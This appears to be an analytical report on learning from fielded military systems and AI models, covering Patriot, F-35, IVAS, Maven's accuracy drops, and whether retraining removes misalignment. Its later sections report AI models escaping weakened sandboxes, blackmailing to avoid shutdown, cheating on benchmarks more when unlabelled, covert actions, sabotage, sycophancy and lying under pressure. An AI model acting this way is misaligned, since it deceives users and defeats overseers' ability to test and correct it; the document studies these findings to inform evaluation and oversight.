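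The US services did accept partial performance in aircraft with the new computers. The software did not work properly on these computers, so Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, had to store finished aircraft for about a year. In July 2024 the services began to accept them with a cut-down version of the software, which allowed pilots to train but lacked combat capabilities that older F-35s already had. By September 2025 the company had delivered 158 of these aircraft, but the US services had not received one that was ready for combat. Using the aircraft only for training limited the harm that software faults could do. But pilots can't discover faults in combat functions that are switched off, and they would need those functions in a war.

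Lockheed Martin's factory improved more steadily than its software. According to programme reports, the number of defects that got past the final checks on new aircraft fell by 63 per cent between 2016 and 2023, although squadrons still find some. Workers who build the same aircraft many times see the same mistakes recur, which gives them many chances to correct each one. Such progress is harder to measure in the software, partly because pilots often leave in-flight resets out of their reports.

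### A headset that soldiers kept rejecting

Soldiers easily found faults in the Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS), an augmented-reality headset that Microsoft developed for close combat. They gave the first version poor reviews in operational testing, and the Army skipped operational testing of the second. The Army produced almost 10,000 headsets of the two versions, which soldiers found difficult to wear and no better than the equipment they already had, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026). Nearly all of these headsets will stay in storage. Microsoft was supposed to improve comfort and low-light performance in a third version but did not improve them enough. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) puts the programme's estimated cost at $1.8 billion.

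Soldiers told the Army that the IVAS helmet was too heavy, a problem that was easy to notice. In its annual assessment, GAO fully credits the programme with collecting user feedback but blames the programme's failure largely on not building that feedback into the design. IVAS would therefore have met the Pentagon's new feedback criterion if officials had checked only whether the programme collected feedback. A better measure would be how many of the reported problems the next version fixed.

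The trials helped to keep a poor headset off the battlefield. The Army is using 400 of the third-version headsets to help design a successor, which it has handed to another company, Anduril, and it says the new programme builds on what it learned from IVAS. But the Army made a costly mistake by producing thousands of headsets with little evidence from realistic trials that soldiers would want to wear them.

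### Why the successes are harder to find

These audits are good evidence of how improvement in steps goes wrong, but we can't tell from them how often it does, because they focus on failures. Nobody asks auditors to investigate a fault that engineers repaired before it hurt anyone. GAO examined Patriot's clock because 28 people had died. The six wartime changes to Patriot's software presumably prevented some failures, but no one has counted them. GAO wrote its June 2026 report for a House subcommittee that had asked about waste, and chose its examples accordingly. DOT&E also exists partly to find deficiencies.

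Reviews of weapons programmes also tend to leave out the programmes that most resemble AI. GAO's annual assessment covers 104 of the Pentagon's costliest weapon programmes, mostly ships, aircraft, missiles and satellites. It excluded two programmes that had moved to the Software Acquisition Pathway, Hegseth's preferred route for software. Because it selects programmes by cost, it would also miss cheap, useful software that a small team improved every week.

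Some programmes have had success. The Air Force's F-15EX fighter started with mature technologies, went through a fast-track programme and reached full-rate production within five years. The Army has placed two radars of the type that will replace Patriot's on Guam, and says soldiers there are already giving it feedback for upgrades. It doesn't expect the radar to be ready for general operation until late in fiscal 2027, so it is too early to tell how well those upgrades will work.

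Slower, more traditional programmes have a poor record as well. In April 2026 the Space Force cancelled a new control system for GPS satellites after more than 13 years of development and $7 billion. GAO had found in 2019 that the programme was not incorporating users' feedback and had a growing list of unresolved problems. Keeping users away until the end therefore doesn't necessarily help a programme find its faults sooner than early fielding would.

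### Whether the fast track is faster

The Pentagon's main fast track for weapons, the middle tier of acquisition, gives a programme five years to develop a prototype or field a product. GAO reviewed 23 of the most expensive programmes on this track and, in July 2026, reported growing evidence that programmes using it "are not delivering fieldable capabilities faster". Some were finishing their time on the fast track with nothing that troops could use. One of these, which is replacing the engines of the B-52 bomber, will need 14 years in all to provide an initial capability. Of four programmes that have entered the fast track since 2018 to field a product rather than develop a prototype, only one has fully moved into production.

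GAO blames much of this on starting too early. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of 40 programmes entered the fast track with immature technologies. GAO considers most technologies mature once they reach level seven on a nine-level readiness scale, and some of these programmes began with technologies at level three or four. Engineers then had to invent the parts while trying to assemble the product. GAO recommended that the Pentagon require mature technologies at the start, or develop immature ones separately, and the Pentagon agreed.

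GAO still strongly favours iteration, but its findings suggest that many of the Pentagon's fast-track programmes have done little of it, despite being described as iterative. GAO wants each programme to begin with a minimum viable product, the smallest set of features that users would find valuable, and to add other features as they become ready. The successful companies it studied also review each product at least every six months and drop ideas that aren't working. Only nine of the 23 fast-track programmes planned to start with a minimum viable product and build on it. In a wider group of 48 programmes, 45 collected users' feedback or planned to, but only 13 had or planned formal agreements to keep users involved during development.

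A fast-track programme can miss its five-year target and still finish sooner than the average major programme, which now expects to take more than 12 years to deliver its first usable capability. These findings therefore don't show that the ordinary route is quicker. GAO's 23 programmes are also a minority of the 110 or so on the fast track.

AI vendors have an advantage over missile makers because they can offer a model that already works, and the Pentagon may well find it easy to field AI quickly. But GAO's level seven requires a demonstration in a realistic operational setting, and a language model's success in office work does not meet that requirement for choosing targets.

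### Which links held

Improving weapons in steps helped most with diagnosis. Patriot's engineers were already modifying the software for the war when the Israeli data arrived, so they could act on it within days. Incremental development also gave users and testers a regular way to report what they found. It helped less with noticing faults that weren't obvious. Soldiers would have complained about an uncomfortable headset under any procurement system, and it took a data recorder to expose Patriot's drifting clock.

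However often engineers updated a weapon, whether a fault appeared in time depended on how it was used. Israeli crews happened to run their batteries long enough to reveal the clock error. The interceptors stayed in their silos because no attack came, so combat use could not reveal their faults.

These programmes had the most trouble with repair. The Army could not get a working correction to Dhahran in time, and the Missile Defense Agency chose to leave known faults in its interceptors. F-35 engineers broke old functions while adding or repairing others, and IVAS went through three versions without solving its users' main complaints. None of these systems concealed its faults, and all but Patriot's clock error were fairly easy to recognise. Patriot's engineers could also find the faulty calculation, correct it and check the arithmetic. Engineers who retrain a language model have no single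 calculation to check, and must infer from its later behaviour whether the fault has gone.

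## Whether lessons from one setting or model hold in the next

Engineers who judge a retrained model by its later behaviour learn only how it behaves in the conditions where it was observed. When war changes those conditions or the vendor releases a new version of the model, months of good results may be a poor guide to its future behaviour.

### How war changes what a model meets

Soldiers may use a model in terrain or weather its developers had no pictures of. They may connect it to a different camera, or use it to look for equipment that is newer than the training data or half destroyed. An enemy studies what works against it and changes tactics, as Russia did with the missiles that Ukraine's Patriots had been stopping. Moving from exercises to combat can bring all these changes at once, along with smoke, wreckage and failing communications.

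Some wartime conditions are missing from the training data. Others are present but rare, and the war makes them common. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) treat these as separate problems in *WILDS*. A change in how common conditions are is easier to overlook, because an average score can hide it. If a model recognises 70 per cent of objects in the desert and 30 per cent in the jungle, and one image in 100 comes from the jungle, its overall score is 69.6 per cent. When the unit using it moves into the jungle, the score falls to 30 per cent, although the model has not changed.

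Those two success rates are real figures for Maven's models in Afghanistan and the Philippines, reported in *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson's book on the programme.

### Maven in the desert, the jungle and the snow

Maven's team started in the Middle East and Africa because American drones were already filming there. In Somalia in 2017, the algorithms labelled clouds as flying school buses. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reports that special operators there later found the software useful at times, although more than half its detections were wrong. The algorithms improved with use in the desert, but in the Philippines the objects were different and the background was green. Manson told The Wire China that accuracy there fell to 30 per cent or lower.

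Much the same thing happened in Ukraine in 2022. The algorithms failed to recognise objects in snow and could not tell an intact tank from one with its turret blown off, so they could not be used to judge whether a strike had worked. Detection scores fell to between 10 and 30 per cent. The scores began to recover after the Americans collected more satellite images, including pictures of the long column of Russian tanks on the road to Kyiv, and had vendors retrain the algorithms.

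Manson has given two accounts of how quickly this repair happened. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), she recalls algorithms being retrained overnight, but she told The Wire China that the recovery "took time". Both can be true, since one night of retraining may fix only part of the problem. Russia invaded in February, and Kraus writes that by May the 18th Airborne Corps was frequently passing likely targets to the Ukrainians. The snow had also melted by then, which would have improved the scores even without the engineers' work.

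Figures published two years later suggest that snow was still a problem. *NYT* (York, 2024), an article in the Kyiv Independent, relays Bloomberg's finding that Maven's accuracy was about 60 per cent, against 84 per cent for soldiers, and fell to 30 per cent in snow. Those figures are now dated, and they may come from different sensors and algorithms from those used in 2022. But if the systems are roughly comparable, Maven's users found the fault in the first weeks of the war and engineers had not fully fixed it two winters later.

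A score for recognising tanks also leaves out false alarms. *Point, click, destroy* reports that long after Maven reached Ukraine, it was still making ten incorrect detections in every square kilometre it assessed. Suppose it searched 1,000 square kilometres containing 100 real vehicles and found 60 of them. Analysts would also face about 10,000 false detections, so fewer than one in 100 of the objects Maven marked would be real vehicles.

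More recent reports give few numbers. In 2023 the Pentagon began a large effort to collect images of Chinese ships, and in the summer of 2025 officials showed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff an algorithm that could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer. Manson says accuracy at sea is still lower than anyone would want. Some boats have only one camera, and a drop of spray on the lens can interrupt tracking. Attempts to put target recognition on board drones have not succeeded. Meanwhile, Harper (2026) reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that the number of people using Maven had passed 100,000, about twice the figure Stanley had given Congress four months earlier. With more users, Maven will probably be used in more kinds of terrain and weather.

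Ukraine has built a system trained on its own combat footage from the war in which the system is used. It analyses more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and detects about 70 per cent of enemy targets, according to ministry figures in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s new AI platform trains weapons on five million frames*. This detection rate isn't directly comparable with Maven's scores, because the cameras and targets differ, but it suggests that a model can miss many targets even when its developers have plenty of local data.

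Success at one task also may not carry over to the decision that depends on it. In October 2019, during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, reports that the vehicle was carrying three farm workers home from an olive press. Two died and the third lost an arm. The US military rejected the survivor's claim and has not released the results of a second review. If Shabibi's account is right, Maven detected the vehicle correctly, but the commander could not have learned who was inside from any measure of how well it detects vehicles. Shabibi finds no evidence that Maven made targeting more accurate, though the Pentagon publishes too little for anyone to prove the opposite.

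### How far accuracy falls in a new setting

Objects may be harder to spot in the Philippine jungle, in which case even a model trained there would do badly. To tell whether the setting is hard or just unfamiliar to the model, researchers need to test two models on the same images, one trained on examples from that setting and one not.

When Koh and colleagues built WILDS, a collection of ten datasets from real applications, they compared, where they could, models trained only in one setting with models also trained on some data from the new one. In one dataset, models had to judge from satellite images how people used a piece of land, for example as a shopping centre or a school. A model trained only on images from earlier years scored 32.3 per cent in the region where it did worst, while one whose training included some images from the later period scored 48.6 per cent. In another dataset,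 a model trained to find heads of wheat in European fields scored 49.6 per cent on fields elsewhere, against 63.3 per cent for one also trained on some of those fields.

Accuracy fell in all ten datasets. Tumour-detection models scored 93.2 per cent on tissue slides from familiar hospitals and 70.3 per cent on slides from a new one. Koh and colleagues also tried three training methods that other researchers had designed for such changes. On the satellite images, all three did slightly worse than ordinary training. They clearly helped only in detecting abusive online comments. The best of them raised the lowest group score on that task from 56 to 70 per cent, still far below the average of 92.2 per cent.

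WILDS dates from 2020, and its models were small by current standards. Koh and colleagues also chose datasets in which accuracy fell a lot, and left out real changes that made little difference, such as moving an object-recognition system for cars from one place to another. Their results therefore show that large drops happen in practice and that examples from the new setting help, but a commander can't use these results to estimate how likely a drop is on the next deployment.

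### Models that score alike and behave differently

A model may also fail in a new setting because its training data never determined how it should behave there. Suppose every tank in the training photographs has a turret and tracks. A model could learn to identify tanks by either feature and would score equally well. The difference would appear only when it was shown a tank with its turret missing.

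D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on familiar data but have learned different things. To find out how much this matters, they trained the same image-recognition model 50 times on the same photographs, changing only the random seed, which sets the arbitrary numbers that training starts from. They tested all 50 on ordinary photographs, corrupted copies, and pictures of everyday objects in unusual settings. They ran the same tests on 30 versions of a larger model that had shared most of their training.

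The table gives the average accuracy of each group, with the standard deviation between models in brackets, in percentage points.

| Test images | 50 smaller models | 30 larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Heavily pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Very low contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Objects in unusual settings | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

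The 50 smaller models performed almost identically on ordinary photographs, but the differences between them were about 24 times as large on pixelated ones. A model's score on ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its score on corrupted ones, nor did its score on one kind of corruption reliably predict its score on another. A buyer who chose among these models by their scores on ordinary photographs would in effect have been choosing at random for performance on corrupted ones.

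New equipment can reveal the same kind of difference. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a model that detects eye disease in photographs of the retina, again changing only the seed. In two of the copies, confidence matched accuracy almost equally well on four familiar types of camera, but the copies clearly differed on a fifth. Clinics that used only the four familiar types could have used either copy for years without seeing the difference.

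Underspecification can also produce a hidden bias. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of a language model to judge how similar two sentences were. All the versions agreed with people's judgments about equally well, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. But they differed greatly in how strongly they associated occupations with one sex. The correlation between those associations and the real share of women in each job ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

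Something similar could explain the hypothetical maintenance scheduler. If available aircraft had nearly always been fit to fly in the training records, those records would fit a model that aimed for availability as well as one that aimed for fitness to fly. The two aims would conflict in a war, when commanders want every aircraft in the air and inspections fall behind. D'Amour and colleagues didn't study agents with goals, so this extends their finding beyond what they tested. Still, a good record may not show which model has learned the right aim.

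Their data also suggest a way to notice unfamiliar conditions. Two of the smaller models, chosen at random, disagreed on about 25 per cent of ordinary photographs and about 51 per cent of photographs showing the same kinds of object in unusual settings. A command that ran two separately trained models could treat a rise in disagreement as a warning, even before anyone knew which model was right. This would not expose a mistake that both models had learned from the same data.

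### When familiar accuracy is a good guide

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) is more encouraging. It compared a wide range of models and found that those that did better on familiar data usually did better on unfamiliar data too. The correlation was strong for everyday photographs, pictures of wild animals from new cameras, and the satellite images in WILDS. It held across different model designs, amounts of training data and lengths of training.

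This is consistent with the drop that Koh and colleagues measured on the same satellite images, because models can all lose accuracy and still keep their ranking. It is also largely consistent with the results of D'Amour and colleagues, who compared models that were nearly equal to begin with. In their table, the larger models beat the smaller ones by about 10 points on ordinary photographs and by 36 points on pixelated ones. So accuracy on familiar data helps a buyer choose between a weak model and a strong one, but it helps little in choosing between two strong ones.

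The relation that Miller and colleagues found was weaker for some artificial corruptions of images and for the tissue slides from a new hospital. Spray on a drone boat's lens or a degraded video link may be more like those corruptions than like a change of region. If so, accuracy on familiar data would be a poorer guide for a drone boat than for a satellite. Average accuracy also measures only how often a model is right, so a cyber-defence agent's higher score would be no evidence against a planted trigger.

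For early fielding, these results support comparing vendors' models on data from ordinary use, then testing the best few in the conditions a unit expects. In 2021 and 2022, Maven's team cut more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen for use in Ukraine. If it had ranked them on clear desert footage, the top two dozen might well have performed almost equally on that footage but very differently in snow.

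### What one model's record says about the next

If the Pentagon had fielded one of D'Amour's 50 models and later retrained it from scratch on the same photographs with a different random seed, the new model could have been noticeably worse on pixelated video, with no change in its ordinary score. Commercial releases change much more than the random seed. Two comparisons from 2026 give an idea of how much behaviour can change between versions.

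In Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise, the rate of severe harm fell from 82 per cent of runs with Claude Mythos 5 to 33 per cent with its successor, Mythos 5.1. Anyone who judged the newer model by experience with the older one would have been too pessimistic. In such a case, replacing the model may remove more of a fault than months of repair, and a commander who knows the current model fails this way should probably take the new one. But the buyer would have needed to test Mythos 5.1 to learn of the improvement, since the record of Mythos 5 would not have shown it.

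In peralice's experiment, Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 53 per cent of runs with a line identifying the task as a benchmark and 57 per cent without it. Fable 5.2 cheated in 7 per cent of runs with the line and 34 per cent without it. If this tentative result is right, the newer model cheated less, but labelled tests understated its cheating much more. Based on the small gap for Fable 5.1, a tester could reasonably have expected Fable 5.2 to cheat in only about 7.5 per cent of unlabelled runs.

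Some simple algebra shows what frequent replacement does to accumulated evidence. Let q₀ be the chance that a newly delivered model has a particular fault, before anybody has used it. Let q₁ be the lower chance that remains once a model has built up a good record. Let s be the probability that a successor matches its predecessor in this respect; if it doesn't match, treat it as a new model about which nothing is known. After k replacements, the chance that the current model has the fault is

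q₀ − sᵏ × (q₀ − q₁)

Suppose that one new model in ten has the fault, that a long record has cut the chance that the current model has it to 1 per cent, and that s is 0.8. After one replacement, the chance rises to 2.8 per cent. After a year, it is 5.4 per cent if the model is replaced every four months and 9.4 per cent if it is replaced every month, which is close to the 10 per cent it would be if the first model had never been used. Each later model would also build up a short record, so the chance would rise less than these figures suggest.

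Engineers could estimate s by running both versions through the same cases. They would need a separate estimate for each kind of fault, because two versions may behave alike on nearly all office work but differently when a task turns out to be impossible.

A change of vendor probably lowers s further. Claude has powered Maven's language functions, but CSIS reported that in 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using it within six months. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have agreed to supply models on classified networks. Palantir says its software works with many companies' models, which should make the switch easier for users. But an analyst might see the same screen after a switch and trust the new model because of experience with the old one. Commanders could infer little about how a competitor's model handles an ambiguous order from whatever they learned about Claude during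 the Iran war.

What engineers learn about a setting stays useful longer than what they learn about a particular model. Images of burnt-out tanks that one algorithm failed to recognise remain useful after it is replaced, as do records of orders that confused a planning agent. If engineers kept each failure as a test case for later models, the Pentagon would lose much less by replacing models often, although it would still know nothing about faults unique to the new model.

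### Changes that field data can repair

Field data can repair a model if the new condition recurs, if somebody can collect and correctly label examples of it, and if it lasts long enough for retraining to be worthwhile. Ukraine's snow met all of these requirements. An enemy who keeps changing tactics may not meet the last one. If the enemy makes a change every C days, and engineers need R days to notice it and retrain the model, the model is up to date for a fraction of the time equal to

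1 − R / C

With R at three days, the model is up to date 90 per cent of the time against an enemy who changes once a month, and 25 per cent of the time against one who changes every four days. If the enemy changes every three days or faster, the model is never up to date. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that Ukrainian companies deal with this by training small models on small datasets, so that they can retrain the models quickly. A small model trained on this month's battlefield will probably be less useful on another, so their method depends on continuous retraining.

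Even a fast cycle doesn't help at the start of a war, because the first correction still takes R days. Manson makes this point about an algorithm not yet adapted to the local terrain or the enemy's weapons. If strikes came at the pace of the first day in Iran, a fault that appeared only in combat could affect many of them before anyone had collected an example.

The Pentagon can prepare for changes it expects, as it has tried to by photographing Chinese ships. This takes time and cooperation. Training one algorithm may require 10,000 accurately labelled images. When Maven's team wanted data for finding submarines, it discovered that the Navy's patrol aircraft wiped their hard drives after every mission.

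Labels can also be unreliable. Maven first relied on volunteers from the armed services, who labelled images inconsistently and sometimes scrawled expletives on them when they got fed up. Operators in the field could supply labels as they work, but Kraus reports that one officer described accepting the algorithm's conclusions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." If engineers treated those clicks as correct answers, retraining would teach the model to repeat any mistakes the officer let through.

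For some changes, nobody will have thought to collect data. Manson describes a trial in which one boat was towing an autonomous boat out to sea. The autonomous boat accidentally switched into autonomous mode, turned and capsized the towing boat, then headed towards its captain in the water. The testers stopped the trial and wrote new safety procedures. Even many hours of recordings of the boat sailing normally might never have included it taking control while under tow.

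## Whether corrections remove misalignment from a trained model

New safety procedures can keep a crew out of an autonomous boat's way, but they don't change what the boat will do. To change how a fielded AI model behaves, engineers can rewrite its instructions, add a filter, train it further or go back to an earlier version. Only further training changes the model itself, and its effects are the hardest to predict.

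### Instructions, filters, retraining and rollback

Engineers can rewrite a model's system prompt in minutes. The new wording helps only as far as the model follows instructions, and Claude Mythos 5 followed a reminder of its limits much less often after taking a few more steps.

A filter is a separate program that checks requests, answers or actions and blocks some of them. It leaves the model's tendencies in place, so anyone who runs the model without it, as testers deliberately did before the Claude break-ins of 2026, gets the unfiltered behaviour. Pogorelec (2026) explains in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 share one underlying model, but Fable has stricter filters for cybersecurity and biology. When these filters block a request, an older model answers instead. In early testing, Fable's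 filters blocked about 55 per cent fewer requests than the previous version's, and Anthropic says the protection is as robust as before.

In further training, engineers give the model new prompts, score its answers, and adjust it to make high-scoring answers more likely. In a rollback, they restore the previous version. This removes any fault the latest update introduced, along with the update's improvements, but not faults the previous version already had.

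Unlike Patriot's clock software, a neural network has no line of code that engineers could correct to stop it flattering people or exceeding its authority. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and many of them affect several kinds of answer at once. Suppose engineers train a model on a single example. Let L be the model's error on that example, and let g measure its behaviour in some other situation, such as the probability that it will get round a restriction. One small training step changes g by about

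−η × (∇L · ∇g)

Here η is the size of the step, and ∇L and ∇g are lists of how sensitive L and g are to each weight. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The other behaviour stays the same only if that sum is zero, and engineers have no general way to guarantee that.

This spreading is often useful, because a few thousand examples can improve a model's conduct in situations that none of them describes. But engineers can't tell from the examples where else the behaviour has changed, so they have to test for it. Even F-35 engineers, who could read their own code, kept breaking functions that had worked before.

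### The update that made GPT-4o flatter its users

OpenAI had a clear success in learning from use in April 2025, after it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic: it tried to please users at the expense of helping them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that, besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. This was misalignment, since OpenAI's published rules for its models explicitly discourage sycophancy.

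OpenAI's tests before release had generally looked good. It had also run an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with other users'. Those who received it seemed to like it. Some expert testers, who talk to each new model before release, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. But they were more concerned about tone and style, none explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release test that measured it. The company released the new version based on the favourable results and later called this the wrong decision.

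OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, after two days of watching early use and feedback, it could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday 28 April it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. The faulty update was in use for four days before the rollback started and about five before it finished.

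Users had noticed it quickly. VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread reports of excessive flattery and of support for delusions and destructive ideas. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, had already heard from several journalists who wanted to cover the problem.

Few faults are as easy to catch as this flattery, which could appear in almost any conversation. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If only one in 10,000 of them had complained, OpenAI would have received 50,000 complaints. Users could see the flattery and compare it with the previous week's answers. Each instance was also usually mild, so many could occur before OpenAI had to act. But people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, and encouraging a delusion could do serious harm.

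Supporters of independent testing can also cite this case. The experts' unease was the only warning before release, and OpenAI overruled it. The company has since promised to block releases based on such judgments even when the numbers look good, to test for sycophancy, and to consider an extra trial with volunteers. An expert with the authority to stop the release might have spared users all five days.

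Rolling back the GPT-4o update worked because the previous version behaved better. The rollback probably did not remove sycophancy entirely, since OpenAI had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for some time before the update. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, so it had no ready measure of how much the previous version still showed.

### How users' approval became part of the problem

OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial may have caused the fault in combination. One change rewarded the model for answers that users had given a thumbs-up and penalised it for those given a thumbs-down. Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

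Some invented numbers show how a modest change in the rewards can have this effect. Suppose that an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 for users' approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval makes up a share w of the total reward, the totals are

honest answer: 0.8 × (1 − w) + 0.5 × w = 0.8 − 0.3w

flattering answer: 0.6 × (1 − w) + 0.9 × w = 0.6 + 0.3w

The flattering answer scores higher once w, approval's share of the reward, exceeds one third. Raising that share from 30 to 40 per cent would therefore reverse which answer the model learns to give, even though approval would still make up less than half of the reward.

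The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and on how much people used the model. A model trained to win approval will tend to do well in a test that measures approval. Users' written complaints were more informative because they described what was wrong. In its first statement, which Willison quotes, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

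If squadrons' approval shaped the hypothetical maintenance scheduler in this way, maintenance chiefs would take much longer to complain than ChatGPT's users did, because a postponed inspection doesn't look like flattery.

### Training a model not to act covertly

In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, reported an attempt to train models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly in a test. They gave the models written principles against covert actions and trained them to reason about these principles before acting. The rate of covert actions in OpenAI's o3 model fell from about 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent across 26 kinds of test that differed from the training.

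This is good evidence that training can change a model's behaviour beyond the examples used. But some serious misbehaviour remained. The researchers had also deliberately trained hidden goals into some models, and the new training only partly stopped those models from pursuing them. OpenAI warned that trying to train out such conduct might teach a model to hide it more carefully.

Evaluation awareness makes the 0.4 per cent hard to interpret. The researchers found that models acted covertly less often when something made them more aware of being tested, and more often when something made them less aware. They could not exclude the possibility that this accounted for part of the improvement. In the extreme case, suppose that the retrained model never acts covertly when it recognises a test, and still does so 13 per cent of the time when it doesn't. If it recognises 97 per cent of tests, the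 measured rate is

0.03 × 13% = 0.39%

So a model that had not improved outside tests could produce nearly the same result. Nothing suggests that o3 was such a model, and some of the improvement is probably real. It would be fairer to compare the versions on cases that neither classed as a test, but researchers can't always identify those cases, particularly if a model's output doesn't show how it classed them.

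### Fewer escapes from a weak sandbox

Anthropic has tried to measure what its models do when a restriction fails. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test in which a model receives a routine task inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, with something outside that would help it finish. Recent Claude models reach outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but once outside, they misbehave far less often than earlier models did. According to Pogorelec, Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside its sandbox in 39 per cent of scenarios, compared with 3.3 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 3.1 per cent for Mythos 5.2.

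The first drop is too large to dismiss, but it is between two different models, not one model before and after a repair. Developers change a great deal from one model to the next, so the percentages don't show what helped. The second drop may be chance, so the newest model may be no better on this measure. At rates this low, Anthropic would need to run each model through about 60,000 scenarios for a difference of 0.2 percentage points to be statistically significant at the usual 95 per cent level.

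Training is only part of Anthropic's approach. O'Rahilly and Kaviani also tried describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, automatically checking each action before it runs, and giving the model tools to report weaknesses in the sandbox. Such measures cut the rate at which models reached outside the sandbox by up to 96 per cent. With the largest reduction, a model that reached outside a third of the time would still do so about 1.3 per cent of the time. A military unit would need to keep those measures running, because the model's own tendency would return without them.

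Anthropic used the Siren test both to tune the automatic check and to measure its effect, so it would need new scenarios to find out whether the check works as well elsewhere.

Outside readers may also struggle to judge what such results show together. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees with Anthropic that the risk from misalignment in Mythos 5.2 is still low, but calls the company's assessments of how risk changes from model to model "a function of vibes". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August before that model's release, lists as one limitation that misalignment confined to particular contexts may be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects.

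### Known faults that came back

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) names two tendencies behind the break-ins: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Before the break-ins, the company had already described both in the documents it publishes with new models, but its later training had not removed them.

Finding the cause of misalignment can take longer than detecting it. In 2025 researchers discovered that, in fictional dilemmas, models from several companies, including Anthropic's Claude 4 family, would sometimes blackmail engineers to avoid being shut down. Anthropic says it clearly needed better safety training but did not know at first what was causing the behaviour. Since the 2026 incidents, the company has added a hacking exercise with no permitted solution to its release tests. It also says it has renewed its efforts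 to fix or remove training exercises that reward misbehaviour. This is more promising than punishing each bad act, because it tries to stop the model from learning the behaviour. But the company adds that this work gets harder as models advance.

Newer models can also improve in one respect and get worse in another. Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5 in the simulated hacking exercise, but Anthropic reports that it is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models and more often follows instructions to lie. UK AISI found that an early version of Mythos was about twice as likely as Claude Opus 4.6 to continue sabotaging safety research, although it never started sabotage unprompted. Nobody has shown that correcting one trait in these models caused another to worsen. Still, a buyer who tested only the trait that had caused trouble would have missed a decline in another.

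UK AISI also analysed cybersecurity tests and found that every model tried to cheat some of the time. More capable models did not cheat consistently more or less than weaker ones, and the institute concluded that training methods, including alignment training, substantially affect how often models cheat. Vendors can therefore reduce cheating through training, but buyers shouldn't expect it to disappear simply because models become more capable.

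### Automated repair of faults that people can measure

AI may be able to repair a fault quickly once somebody can measure it. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes teams of AI agents that worked on ten failures in small open models, including deception, sycophancy, seeking power, and obeying instructions hidden in documents. Each agent read the research literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes on one chip and saw the score. It kept trying for up to 48 hours.

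The scoring made it hard to succeed by narrow tricks. Each failure had three to five tests. For each test, a separate program calculated how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score the new method had closed:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The program then took the geometric mean of the shares, which multiplies them together, so a method that made no progress on one test scored zero overall. It disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. The agents never saw the test questions, and the researchers kept one further test for each failure entirely secret.

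The agents reduced all ten failures. Anthropic reports that their best methods closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap and beat the original model on every secret test. Most of the improvement carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large, but it did not generalise when the agents worked towards only one test. An engineer who trained a military model against the single example in an operator's report might well get the same result.

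The method also worked on a much stronger model. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 repair an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of its alignment training. Using just over 2,000 training examples, Sonnet 5 closed 65 per cent of the gap within 60 hours, compared with 72 per cent for the version that Anthropic released. If vendors can do this reliably, they could correct a well-understood fault between one Pentagon update and the next.

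The share of the gap left open varied widely between methods, reaching 74 per cent in the worst case. Secret tests and simulated conversations gave the researchers an independent check, but Anthropic describes such evaluations as only proxies for misalignment in the real world. It also notes that some failures may be too rare or too new for anyone to have built a test, and that the methods may have damaged abilities nobody measured. It says it did not check whether the repairs survive extensive further training on other tasks, which would matter to any buyer whose vendors keep training their models.

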